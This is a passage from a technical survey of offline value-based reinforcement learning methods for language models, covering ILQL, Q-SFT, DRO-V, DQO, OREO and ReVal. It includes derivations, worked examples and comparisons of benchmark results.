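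For a language model, this penalty is exactly the next-token cross-entropy loss from ordinary training, with action values in place of the network's usual scores for each token, so it takes little compute. But minimising the penalty alone would make each action value equal to the logarithm of the token's probability under the behaviour policy, plus a constant. With a large $\alpha$, the values therefore measure how common a token is rather than how good it is.

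### A maximum over logged actions only

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking for the value of an unlogged action at all. Their method, IQL, uses expectile regression, which is least squares with different weights for errors in the two directions. With $u$ for the target minus the estimate, the loss is

$$L_\kappa(u) = \begin{cases} \kappa\,u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0, \\ (1-\kappa)\,u^2 & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

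(Most papers write $\tau$ for $\kappa$, but here $\tau$ is already the coefficient of the KL penalty.) At $\kappa = 0.5$ this is ordinary regression, which estimates the average. At $\kappa = 0.9$, the loss penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best estimate rises above the average.

If the outcomes are 0 and 1 equally often, the best estimate $m$ minimises $\tfrac12(1-\kappa)m^2 + \tfrac12\kappa(1-m)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-\kappa)m = \kappa(1-m)$, so $m = \kappa$. The 0.5 expectile is therefore 0.5, and the 0.9 expectile is 0.9. The table also includes the film reviews that open with "The movie wasn't", where only a fifth of the outcomes are 1.

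| $\kappa$ | Half the outcomes are 1 | A fifth of the outcomes are 1 | Better opening (the other scores 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | The movie was |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | The movie was |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | The movie wasn't |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | The movie wasn't |

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\kappa$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches but never exceeds the largest value that can occur in the data, so a token outside the log can't raise it. In practice people set $\kappa$ well below 1, because near 1 the estimate depends on a few extreme samples. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting the expectile too high cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

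IQL uses two losses to avoid crediting actions for lucky outcomes. Applying the expectile directly to the logged returns would value a weak sales pitch as if it could reliably achieve a sale, even if it had happened to reach a customer who had already decided to buy. IQL instead fits $Q$ to $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ with ordinary squared error, which averages over whatever the customer might do. The expectile loss then fits $V$ to the values of $Q$ at logged actions, so the optimism applies only to the model's own choices.

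### Implicit Language Q-Learning

Snell and colleagues adapted IQL to text as Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), and added the CQL penalty. For each logged response, the loss is

$$\sum_t \Big[\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2 + L_\kappa\big(\hat Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big) - \alpha \log \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s_t,a)}}\Big].$$

One term fits the action values, another fits the state values to an upper expectile of those action values, and the third penalises high values for unlogged tokens. $V(s_{t+1})$ is zero after the response ends.

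$\hat Q$ comes from a target network, a copy of the value network that moves 0.5% of the way towards the original at each update. Without the copy, $Q$ and $V$ would each be trained on the other's latest errors. The value network has two separately initialised outputs for $Q$, and $\hat Q$ is the lower of the target network's two predictions, which gives some further protection against overestimates.

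No policy takes part in this training. Snell and colleagues separately fine-tune a model $\hat\mu$ to imitate the log, and combine the two when generating text:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \hat\mu(a|s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big).$$

In other words, they add $\beta(Q-V)$ to each token's log-probability and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, suppose $\hat\mu$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their action values are 0.2 and 0.6. With $\beta = 4$ the second token's probability rises to 0.68, and with $\beta = 16$ it rises to 0.996. $V$ is the same for every token at a given position, so it cancels in the rescaling and matters only during training. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives one decoding rule with $Q$ for Monte Carlo values and another with $Q - V$ for ILQL, but the two rules are equivalent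 because $V$ cancels.

The decoding formula resembles the optimal policy for the penalised objective, with $\hat\mu$ as the reference policy and $\beta = 1/\tau$, but the two policies differ because an expectile is not a soft value. Methods built on the soft Bellman equation target the optimal policy directly.

The formula also shows why the CQL penalty helps. Suppose a nonsense token has probability 0.0001 under $\hat\mu$, and the network overestimates its advantage by 1 while the other tokens have advantage 0. With $\beta = 16$, its weight grows by a factor of about 9 million, and the model will almost certainly write it. Snell and colleagues found that removing unlikely tokens from $\hat\mu$ before decoding, instead of using the penalty, often worked too but needed more tuning.

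A developer can change $\beta$ after training, but a high setting makes the text repetitive. In a small study of Reddit comments, people judged the outputs at $\beta = 4$ more diverse than those at $\beta = 32$ in 282 of 289 comparisons.

### What the GPT-2 experiments showed

The experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, and are mainly of historical interest. Snell and colleagues designed the first experiment to separate multi-step from single-step learning, using the word-guessing game Wordle. In their log, 9% of games came from a strong player, 45.5% from a mediocre one, and 45.5% from a saboteur who copied the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them. Strong openings therefore usually ended badly. ILQL more often gave the strong opening the higher action values, while single-step learning did the opposite. This confirms that the mechanism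 works, but only on data designed to require it.

The researchers also tried Wordle games that people had posted on Twitter. The posts showed only the coloured feedback, so the researchers filled in words that would have produced it. The score is minus the number of wrong guesses. ILQL scored −2.13, single-step learning −2.23 and plain imitation −2.61. Single-step learning therefore achieved most of ILQL's gain over imitation.

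The main dialogue test used Visual Dialogue, in which the model asks questions to identify a hidden image. The model loses a point for every turn in which a second system still can't pick out the image well enough. Snell and colleagues then added a two-point penalty for answers of exactly "yes" or "no". A stricter version also penalised other uninformative answers.

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
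|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Fine-tuning on the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning on all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

On the standard reward, ILQL gained nothing because the logged questions were already close to optimal. On the yes/no reward, single-step learning accounts for most of the improvement over imitation (from −10.85 to −5.91), and multi-step learning adds only 0.34. The reported uncertainties are 0.13 and 0.14, so this smaller difference is inconclusive. ILQL also had a tuning advantage, because Snell and colleagues reported its best result from twelve combinations of $\kappa$ and $\beta$, but the best from three settings of $\beta$ for single-step learning. Under the stricter penalty the gap is 1.06, which is clearer evidence for multi-step learning.

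(Choosing the best setting meant generating new dialogues and scoring them. The training was strictly offline, but the tuning was not.)

ILQL was fairly easy to tune compared with other multi-step methods. On the yes/no reward, its score had a standard deviation of 0.46 across settings, against 1.98 for a token-level version of CQL, whose best score was only −7.32. Single-step learning varied even less, at 0.35. ILQL's other drawback is that it needs more computation. It took twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning and used three transformers during training and two during generation.

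Applying values to every token made generation faster than ranking whole utterances. Token-level ILQL took 5.1 seconds per dialogue and scored −5.57. A version that sampled several complete questions and chose the one with the highest value took 22.1 seconds and scored slightly worse, at −5.89. CHAI, an earlier method that applies CQL to whole utterances, matched ILQL's score but took 12.1 seconds and was more sensitive to its settings.

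### Noisy labels and responses that never recur

A long response almost never appears twice in a log, so training with squared error averages out noisy labels only if the network predicts similar values for similar texts.

The expectile can overestimate a prompt's value when the network memorises noisy ratings. For example, ten responses to one prompt might each have a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, start with a different token and be rated once. If six get a thumbs-up and the network memorises the ratings, the first tokens have action values of 1 or 0, and the 0.9 expectile puts the prompt's value at 0.93. The true value is 0.6, since no response is better than any other, and ordinary regression would return 0.6 even with memorised labels. Early stopping and a smaller value network can reduce memorisation, but a high $\kappa$ always carries this risk when each response has one noisy rating.

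Snell and colleagues tested robustness to noise on 4 million Reddit comments, using an automatic toxicity filter to provide the rewards. They randomly relabelled each comment that the filter rated moderately toxic as harmless or highly toxic. ILQL still never produced a toxic comment. The average reward from fine-tuning on the comments labelled harmless fell from −0.74 to −1.61, because the fine-tuned model now imitated some toxic ones.

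This is good evidence that learned values can average over noise, but it doesn't show that a high expectile is safe. The noise affected a recognisable kind of comment, so the network could learn that such comments are risky. Single-step learning did equally well. All the Reddit experiments used $\kappa = 0.6$, only slightly above the 0.5 that gives the mean.

Long responses also provide little data for estimating expectiles. After the first few words, most logged texts have exactly one continuation, and every expectile of a single number is that number. So any improvement on the behaviour policy has to come from similar passages elsewhere in the log.

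### Where planning several steps ahead pays off

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, doubted that Q-learning can gain much from single responses. In a maze, two logged routes may cross, and a method can join the start of one to the end of the other. Text forms a tree with no such crossings. Multi-step values can still help in a tree, as the film reviews show. But if the reward is reliable and nothing intervenes between tokens, the best complete review is already in the log, and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses can find it too. Multi-step values should matter more when a customer or game responds between turns, because a high score may then be due to luck.

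Sodhi and colleagues found ILQL more useful for ranking replies than for writing them. They had a base model write several replies to a customer and used ILQL to pick one. On one customer-service dataset, 28.5% of the chosen replies were close in meaning to the human agent's, compared with 25.1% when the base model ranked its own replies. On film-ticket dialogues, ILQL reached 43.9%, about the same as a simpler method that trains the model to write replies for a requested reward.

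*LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark of multi-turn games and dialogues, offers a broader comparison. It scales scores so that 50 is the average in the log and 100 is the maximum. Both methods in the table use learned values to adjust an imitation model's token probabilities. One is ILQL, and the other learns its values from Monte Carlo targets.

| Task | Monte Carlo values | ILQL |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 75.0 | 99.9 |
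| Maze, position hidden | 52.4 | 76.3 |
| Wordle | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Chess endgames | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| Twenty questions | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guess my city | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Selling a car | 57.2 | 46.3 |

ILQL wins easily in the mazes, where routes do cross, but loses on all three dialogue tasks. These tasks have several turns and uncertain replies, so the tree argument can't fully explain the results. ILQL's one-step targets probably contribute, because they can pick up errors at every token of a long conversation.

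### Reading values from token probabilities

ILQL adds new outputs for $Q$ and $V$ to a pretrained model and initialises them with random weights. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) argue in *Q-SFT* that this discards much of what the model learned in pretraining, because the new outputs bypass the original output layer, which was trained to predict the next token. Their method uses the model's token probabilities as value estimates.

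It requires total rewards between 0 and 1. For each logged token, the developer computes a target value

$$w = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} \frac{p(a|s_{t+1})}{\hat\mu(a|s_{t+1})},$$

where $p$ is a slow-moving copy of the model in training and $\hat\mu$ is an imitation model. The loss is cross-entropy with weight $w$ on the logged token and the remaining $1-w$ spread evenly over all the others. A token that leads to a reward of 1 gets the full weight, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and one that leads to 0 gets none. At the minimum, $p(a|s)$ is roughly the behaviour policy's probability for the token multiplied by its action value. Dividing by $\hat\mu$ recovers the action value, which is why the division appears in the target.

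Suppose the behaviour policy writes token A 80% of the time and B 20%, with action values of 0.5 and 1. Training gives them probabilities of about 0.4 and 0.2, and the other 0.4 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the maximum correctly finds B. (The printed formula takes the maximum over all tokens, including those with almost no probability under $\hat\mu$, where the ratio can be enormous. An implementation presumably has to exclude these or cap the ratio at 1.)

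Hong and colleagues prove that, for all but negligible action values, $p$ lies between the true optimal action value and that value times the behaviour policy's probability. So $p$ never overestimates these values, but it can badly underestimate them for rare tokens. This affects decoding because they multiply $\hat\mu(a|s)$ by $e^{\beta p(a|s)}$ without first dividing $p$ by $\hat\mu$. In the example, A has the larger $p$, so raising $\beta$ makes A, the worse token, more likely. Using the ratio in the exponent would favour B, but with larger errors for rare tokens.

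Despite this, Q-SFT did well in experiments with GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million parameters. It averaged −13.1 on Twenty Questions, against −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for supervised fine-tuning. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it scored 0.63, against 0.55 for supervised fine-tuning. ILQL did slightly better on Wordle, scoring −2.08 against Q-SFT's −2.11. Hong and colleagues trained the Wordle models from random weights, so Q-SFT had no pretraining to preserve there. They did not compare Q-SFT with Monte Carlo values, which beat ILQL on *LMRL Gym*'s dialogues.

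### Results with larger models

Hong and colleagues also trained both methods on a tenth of the twenty-questions log, using GPT-2 models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Q-SFT's lead over ILQL was large for the bigger models, which supports their claim about pretraining. In a household-task simulator, they used LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model with several billion parameters. Q-SFT beat supervised fine-tuning on all six task types, while ILQL did worse than supervised fine-tuning on four and better on one.

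Squared error may itself be part of the problem. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divide the range of possible values into bins and train the network with cross-entropy to predict a probability for each bin. The value estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. With bins at 0.6 and 0.7, for example, a target of 0.63 becomes a probability of 70% on 0.6 and 30% on 0.7. Their preferred version smooths the target over about six neighbouring bins. On ILQL's Wordle data, this improved a 125-million-parameter transformer's performance by about 40%. They attribute the benefit mainly to better handling of noisy targets and of targets that keep moving as the value network changes. The other gains were in Atari games, chess and robotics, so there is little evidence for language tasks. But the change is small and works with any of the value losses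 above, including Monte Carlo regression.

Expectile-style learning remains in use. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* treats ILQL and Monte Carlo values as the two popular choices for offline training on conversations. In robotics, *Learning While Deploying* (2026) keeps IQL's optimistic targets but replaces the single expectile with a predicted distribution of values. But for language models in general, Yang and colleagues find value-based methods rare. One reason they give for the dominance of methods without a value model is practical. A developer can easily sample many responses to the same prompt and compare their scores, which serves much of the same purpose as a value model without using the extra memory. Developers can't do this when training must be strictly offline.

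## Training the policy and the value function together

ILQL learns its values first and then uses them to adjust an imitation model's token probabilities. Another family of methods trains the policy and the value function at the same time, on the same log. These methods start from the formula for the optimal policy under the penalised objective, rearranged as

$$\tau\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

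Computing $V^*$ from its definition requires averaging over every response the reference policy might write, which isn't possible from a log with one or two responses per prompt. The equation above contains no average and holds for each response separately, whatever its source, so a developer can check it on a single logged response. In the running example, with two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and $\tau = 1$, the soft value is 0.62. The better response has $r - V^* = 0.38$, which equals $\log(0.73/0.5)$, and the worse one has $-0.62$, which equals $\log(0.27/0.5)$.

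### From an equation to a loss

The same relation holds at each token. There the action value takes the place of the reward, and it equals the immediate reward plus the value of the text that follows. This gives the soft Bellman equation for a single token:

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}) = r_t - \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Adding this up from position $t$ to the end of the response cancels all the values in between. With $R$ for the final reward, what remains is

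$$V^*(s_t) = R - \tau \sum_{i \ge t} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i|s_i)}.$$

This property is called path consistency, after the 2017 method path consistency learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) adapts that method to language models. It also gives the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the token equation for every text and every token, they must be the optimal ones.

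To train with any of these equations, a developer minimises the squared difference between its two sides, averaged over the log. If the two sides can be made equal for every response, the loss is zero however often each response appears. So in principle the behaviour policy doesn't affect the solution, and the method needs no importance weights.

The log must still contain the relevant responses. If it held only the better response in the example, a value of 1 with an unchanged policy would give zero loss, and so would a value of 0.31 with a policy that always writes the better response. Adding the worse response to the log leaves only one solution, because the two probabilities must sum to 1. Richemond and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimal policy and value are the only minimum if the behaviour policy can produce exactly the responses that the reference policy can. A finite log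 can contain only a small fraction of the possible long texts, so in practice the networks have to generalise from the ones it has.

### DRO-V: one value per prompt

Direct reward optimisation with a value function (DRO-V), from Richemond and colleagues, applies this to whole responses with individual scores. With $\ell_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, the loss is

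$$L(\theta,\phi) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{log}}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V_\phi(x) - \tau\,\ell_\theta\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the value network's. The gradients are

$$\nabla_\phi L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \tau\,\ell_\theta - V_\phi(x)\big)\,\nabla_\phi V_\phi(x)\Big],$$

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\tau\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V_\phi(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta^2\Big].$$

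The value update is ordinary regression with the reward minus $\tau$ times the log-ratio as its target. The policy update makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds the prompt's value and less likely if its reward is below that value. The squared log-ratio term pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, but only on logged responses. This term would have the same gradient as the usual KL penalty if the current policy had generated the responses, but the two gradients differ on a fixed log.

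When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy and every log-ratio is zero. The value targets are then the rewards, 1 and 0 in the example, and the fitted value is 0.5 if the log contains both responses equally often. As the policy improves, the target for the better response falls and the target for the worse one rises, until both reach 0.62. The fitted value then no longer depends on how often each response appears in the log. Plain regression on the rewards would keep the fitted value at 0.5.

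In practice, Richemond and colleagues divide the policy gradient by $\tau$, which they found worked better. (Their printed algorithm also drops the $\tau$ in front of the squared log-ratio. This makes no difference at their default of $\tau = 1$, but it changes the method at other settings.)

### Why an error in the value changes the policy

The term $r - V$ resembles one used in online training, where policy-gradient methods often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward to reduce the noise in their updates. The baseline can be badly wrong without changing the solution, because it multiplies the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$ over the policy's own responses. That average is exactly zero, since making some responses more likely must make others less likely. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states the rule that a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased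 only if its contribution averages to zero, and warns that breaking this rule can lead training to a worse policy.

The rule generally fails on a fixed log, because the average is over the behaviour policy's responses rather than those of the policy being trained. If $V$ is too low, every logged response gets an extra upward push, and the responses that appear most often in the log get the most pushes.

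The table shows the effect in the two-response example when a developer fixes the value and trains only the policy. The second column gives the result of the formula for the optimal policy with the given value. The last two columns give the probability of the better response under the policy that minimises the loss.

| Fixed value | "Probabilities" from the formula | Balanced log | Log with 90% worse responses |
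|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (correct) | 0.73 + 0.27 = 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 + 0.30 = 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 1.23 + 0.45 = 1.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

At 0.5 the formula's probabilities sum to 1.13, so no policy can satisfy both equations and training converges to a compromise. The resulting error is small here but much larger in the bottom right corner, where the developer has used the average reward of a log of mostly bad responses. Nine out of ten terms in the loss then concern the worse response, so the compromise fits that response well and the better one badly.

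Richemond and colleagues bound the error in general. If $\pi_V$ is the policy that minimises the loss for a fixed $V$, then for every response

$$\tau\,\big|\log\pi_V(y|x) - \log\pi^*(y|x)\big| \le 2\,\big|V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\big|\;\max_{y'}\big|1 - \pi_V(y'|x)/\mu(y'|x)\big|,$$

where $V^{\pi_V}$ is the value that would best fit the log for that policy. The bound is zero if the value is right or if the trained policy matches the behaviour policy $\mu$. It is large when the trained policy favours a response that the log rarely contains, which is exactly what a developer hopes for when the log is mostly mediocre.

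One could avoid the value network by substituting the best-fitting value for each prompt into the loss. The loss then becomes the variance of $r - \tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ across responses to the same prompt, which needs at least two responses per prompt. Richemond and colleagues had only one, so they took the variance across a batch of different prompts, which amounts to giving them all the same value. The resulting policy beat the starting model but did not perform as well as DRO-V.

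### How well DRO-V worked

The main comparison was with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), another method for individually rated responses. KTO has no value network and uses the same normalising constant for every prompt in a batch. The experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and the UltraFeedback dataset. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged pairs of outputs.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
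|---|---|---|
| DRO-V beats the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO beats the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V beats KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO-V clearly outperforms KTO at both model sizes, with reported uncertainties of about one percentage point, but its lead is smaller for the larger model. Part of the lead may come from the labels, since DRO-V trained on the dataset's numerical scores, while KTO received only whether each score was above or below the batch average. The models tested are also small and old. However, other models generated the responses in UltraFeedback, so this is a fairer test of learning from another policy's data than most experiments in this area.

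Using one network for both the policy and the value function performed much worse than using two. In shorter runs at the smaller size, separate networks won 76.6% of comparisons with the starting model. Reading the values from the policy network's own outputs reduced this to 55.5%, barely better than no training. Using separate networks but a single value for the whole batch gave 72.1%. Training the value network faster than the policy helped very slightly (79.1% against 78.9%), so the value network's quality seems to depend more on its capacity than on its learning rate.

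### DQO and OREO: a value at every token

DRO-V applies one correction to a whole response. If a solution goes wrong in its fifth line, the first four lines get the same correction as the mistake. The token-level equation allows a separate correction at each position.

Ji and colleagues do this in direct Q-function optimisation (DQO). They derive it from soft actor-critic, a method from robotics and control that trains a policy and value functions together on stored data. DQO has no separate network for action values. It defines them as the state value plus the policy's own log-ratio, so changing the policy changes the action values:

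$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) = V_\phi(s_t) + \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

(Their printed version moves the reference policy's part into the reward, which comes to the same thing.) The losses for one response are

$$L_V = w\sum_t\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G^\lambda_t\big)^2, \qquad L_\pi = w\sum_t\big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - r_t - G^\lambda_{t+1}\big)^2.$$

$G^\lambda$ is the λ-return with the KL penalty subtracted at each token, and $w$ is the response's importance weight, capped at $e$. Gradients do not flow through the returns or the weight.

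Wang, Hao and colleagues call their method offline reasoning optimisation (OREO). It doesn't bootstrap at all. The value network learns to predict the right-hand side of the path-consistency equation, using the current policy's log-ratios. Writing $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio at token $t$ and $T$ for the number of tokens, the policy loss is

$$L_\pi = \frac1T\sum_t\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R + \tau \ell_t + \text{sg}\big[\tau\textstyle\sum_{i>t}\ell_i\big]\Big)^2 + \alpha L_{\text{reg}}.$$

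The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the bracketed expression as a constant. Each token's probability is therefore adjusted using only the error at its own position. Without the stop-gradient, the last token of a 500-token response would appear in all 500 squared terms and the first token in only one, so late tokens would receive far more gradient.

With $\lambda = 1$, DQO's losses match OREO's except for the importance weight and the regularisation term $L_{\text{reg}}$. This term is the KL divergence between the trained policy's and reference policy's next-token probabilities, averaged over positions in the logged response, so computing it requires no new responses. It covers the whole vocabulary, so unlike the squared log-ratio, it also discourages the policy from shifting probability to tokens that the log doesn't contain.

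Both methods assign credit through the state value. Suppose a solution makes a fatal mistake halfway through. An accurate value network predicts failure from then on, so training barely changes the probability of the later tokens. This response lowers the probability of the tokens before the mistake, but other logged solutions that start the same way and succeed raise it again. Since most openings occur only once, this works only if the network gives similar values to similar openings.

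Ji and colleagues give an example in which the model miscopies a relation between two quantities in a word problem. The value stays between 0.60 and 0.80 through the correct lines, drops to 0.10 after the wrong equation, and then falls to nearly zero. Two lines later it climbs back to 0.47, although the final answer is still wrong. The network had already been trained on this response and its label, so the example is weak evidence of the values it would assign to a new response.

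### Are these really soft values?

The fitted values in this example look more like ordinary success rates than like $V^*$, the soft value that the loss is designed to fit. Ji and colleagues used $\tau = 0.03$ with rewards of 0 and 1. With these settings, $V^*$ is 0.97 for a problem that the reference policy solves 40% of the time, and 0.79 even for one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. The fitted value after the first line of the word problem was 0.60.

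This is probably because training stops long before the equation holds. A wrong response has a value target of 0.97 only when its log-ratio reaches about −32, which means the policy has made it roughly $10^{14}$ times less likely. Until then, the targets for wrong responses stay well below the soft value. The trained policy can still be much better than the behaviour policy, but it is probably closer to one round of improvement on the behaviour policy's values than to the theoretical optimum.

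This also helps explain why importance weights made a difference. At the exact solution, every token gives the same estimate of the state value, so the weighting is irrelevant. Before that, the estimates differ, and the weights determine which responses dominate the average. When Ji and colleagues weighted only the value loss, GSM8K accuracy was 56.0%, lower than the 58.7% with no weights, so the weights matter most in the policy loss.

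### Results for DQO

The table gives accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token. The last column shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers first fine-tuned to write long solutions and then trained on harder problems.

| Method | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Long-solution Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.65 | 17.04 | 58.56 |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses | 53.60 | 21.74 | 71.40 |
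| KTO | 50.49 | 18.56 | 61.26 |
| DPO | 63.46 | 23.18 | 68.16 |
| DRO-V | 62.92 | 24.56 | 66.92 |
| DQO | **64.51** | **24.90** | **74.22** |

DQO's lead on Gemma is too small to mean much. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On MATH, the gap over DRO-V is a third of a point. But with long solutions, DQO beats DRO-V by 7.3 points, which fits the idea that a value at every token matters more as responses get longer. On these solutions, fine-tuning on just the correct responses comes within three points of DQO and takes about one hour of training instead of twelve.

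The Gemma scores use $\lambda = 1$, with no bootstrapping in the value targets. At $\lambda = 0.95$, DQO scores 60.20 on GSM8K, below both DPO and DRO-V, so any gain from working token by token doesn't come from one-step temporal-difference updates.

Ji and colleagues also added rewards for intermediate steps, which raised the GSM8K score to 65.04 and the MATH score to 25.22. This gain of about half a point required a lot of extra sampling, because they generated 20 completions from many points within the logged responses to get the rewards.

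### Results for OREO

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested OREO on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They also tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks, with a 2-billion-parameter model. ALFWorld's "unseen" tasks take place in rooms that don't appear in the training tasks.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
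|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.5 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 50.3 | 47.2 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 49.2 | 47.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| OREO | **52.5** | **49.2** | **80.7** | **79.1** |

OREO beat the best alternative by about two points on MATH's 5,000 test problems. Its lead over DPO in ALFWorld's unseen rooms was larger, at ten points, but is less certain because it amounts to 13 of only 134 tasks. Fine-tuning on successes did almost as well as OREO in familiar rooms but gained almost nothing in unseen ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this difference to OREO's use of failed attempts, which is plausible because an agent that has only copied successes has no examples of what to avoid.

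A version of OREO whose policy loss uses only the value of the prompt, much as DRO-V does, scored lower on mathematics than the token-level version. This is the cleanest evidence that the extra token values help, because the data, the model and most of the method stayed the same. A version that treats each reasoning step as one action did about as well as the token-level one, and slightly better on GSM8K. Values for individual tokens may be too noisy for the finer division to improve results.

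The OREO paper's reimplementation of DQO scored 49.4% on MATH with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, three percentage points below OREO. Because the two losses are so similar, the gap probably reflects the regularisation term and the choice of settings more than any difference in principle.

Both sets of experiments use favourable logs. Ji and colleagues used responses from their own starting model, and Wang, Hao and colleagues sampled 10 to 16 responses per mathematics problem, presumably also from their starting model. The training is strictly offline, but the policy was already likely to generate all the logged responses. Neither set of experiments tests an old log generated by different models.

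### Using the value network to search

Training also produces a value network that can score unfinished responses. OREO uses it for beam search, in which the model writes $B$ possible next steps for each of $B$ partial solutions and keeps the $B$ results with the highest values. With $B = 7$, accuracy rose by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, relative to writing a single solution. This requires generating 49 candidate steps for each step of the final solution, so the fair comparison is with another method that uses the same amount of compute, rather than with a single solution. In ALFWorld, where the agent can't try an action and take it back, the model sampled several actions and took the one with the highest value. Most of the benefit came with five samples.

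In theory the value network should be redundant. At the optimum, the change in value over a step equals $\tau$ times the policy's log-ratio for that step, so the policy alone could rank the candidates. In practice the two gave different results. For one wrong line of arithmetic, the value fell from 0.82 to 0.39, while the policy's log-ratios showed a much smaller drop. In a harder example, only the value network ranked the correct step higher. These cases are hand-picked, but a plausible explanation is that the policy scores all possible next tokens from one internal summary of the text so far, whereas the value network takes the new step as input before scoring it. This may also be why DRO-V did much better with two networks.

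### ReVal: reusing recent samples

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models still generates new responses for every update. Yang and colleagues suggest that off-policy values are too hard to estimate because there are so many possible tokens, rewards are rare and responses are long. Several recent methods try to overcome this difficulty without a separate value network. They treat the language model's logits, the raw scores it turns into token probabilities, as action values. Adding the same amount to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits can represent a value.

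Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) minimise one squared Bellman residual per response and prove that their method, *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM), converges to a near-optimal policy. *ShiQ* instead derives a loss for each token, after finding that ordinary Q-learning on the logits doesn't work.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, build on TBRM. Let $V_\theta(x)$ be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at the end of the prompt, and $V_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the same quantity for the reference policy. The loss for their method, ReVal, is

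$$\left(V_\theta(x) - V_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

TBRM lacks the $V_{\text{ref}}$ term, so its loss starts out large even when every reward is zero, because a pretrained model's logits have an arbitrary overall level. The network could correct this by shifting all its logits together, but in a test with zero rewards the policy drifted away from the reference and didn't return. Subtracting $V_{\text{ref}}$ makes the loss start at zero when all rewards are zero.

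ReVal's loss multiplied by $\tau^2$ equals DRO-V's loss, with $\tau(V_\theta - V_{\text{ref}})$ as the value of the prompt. ReVal adds up the token equations before squaring, so the intermediate values cancel and every token in a response gets the same correction, although Wang, Li and colleagues describe ReVal as combining step-by-step signals with a signal from the whole response.

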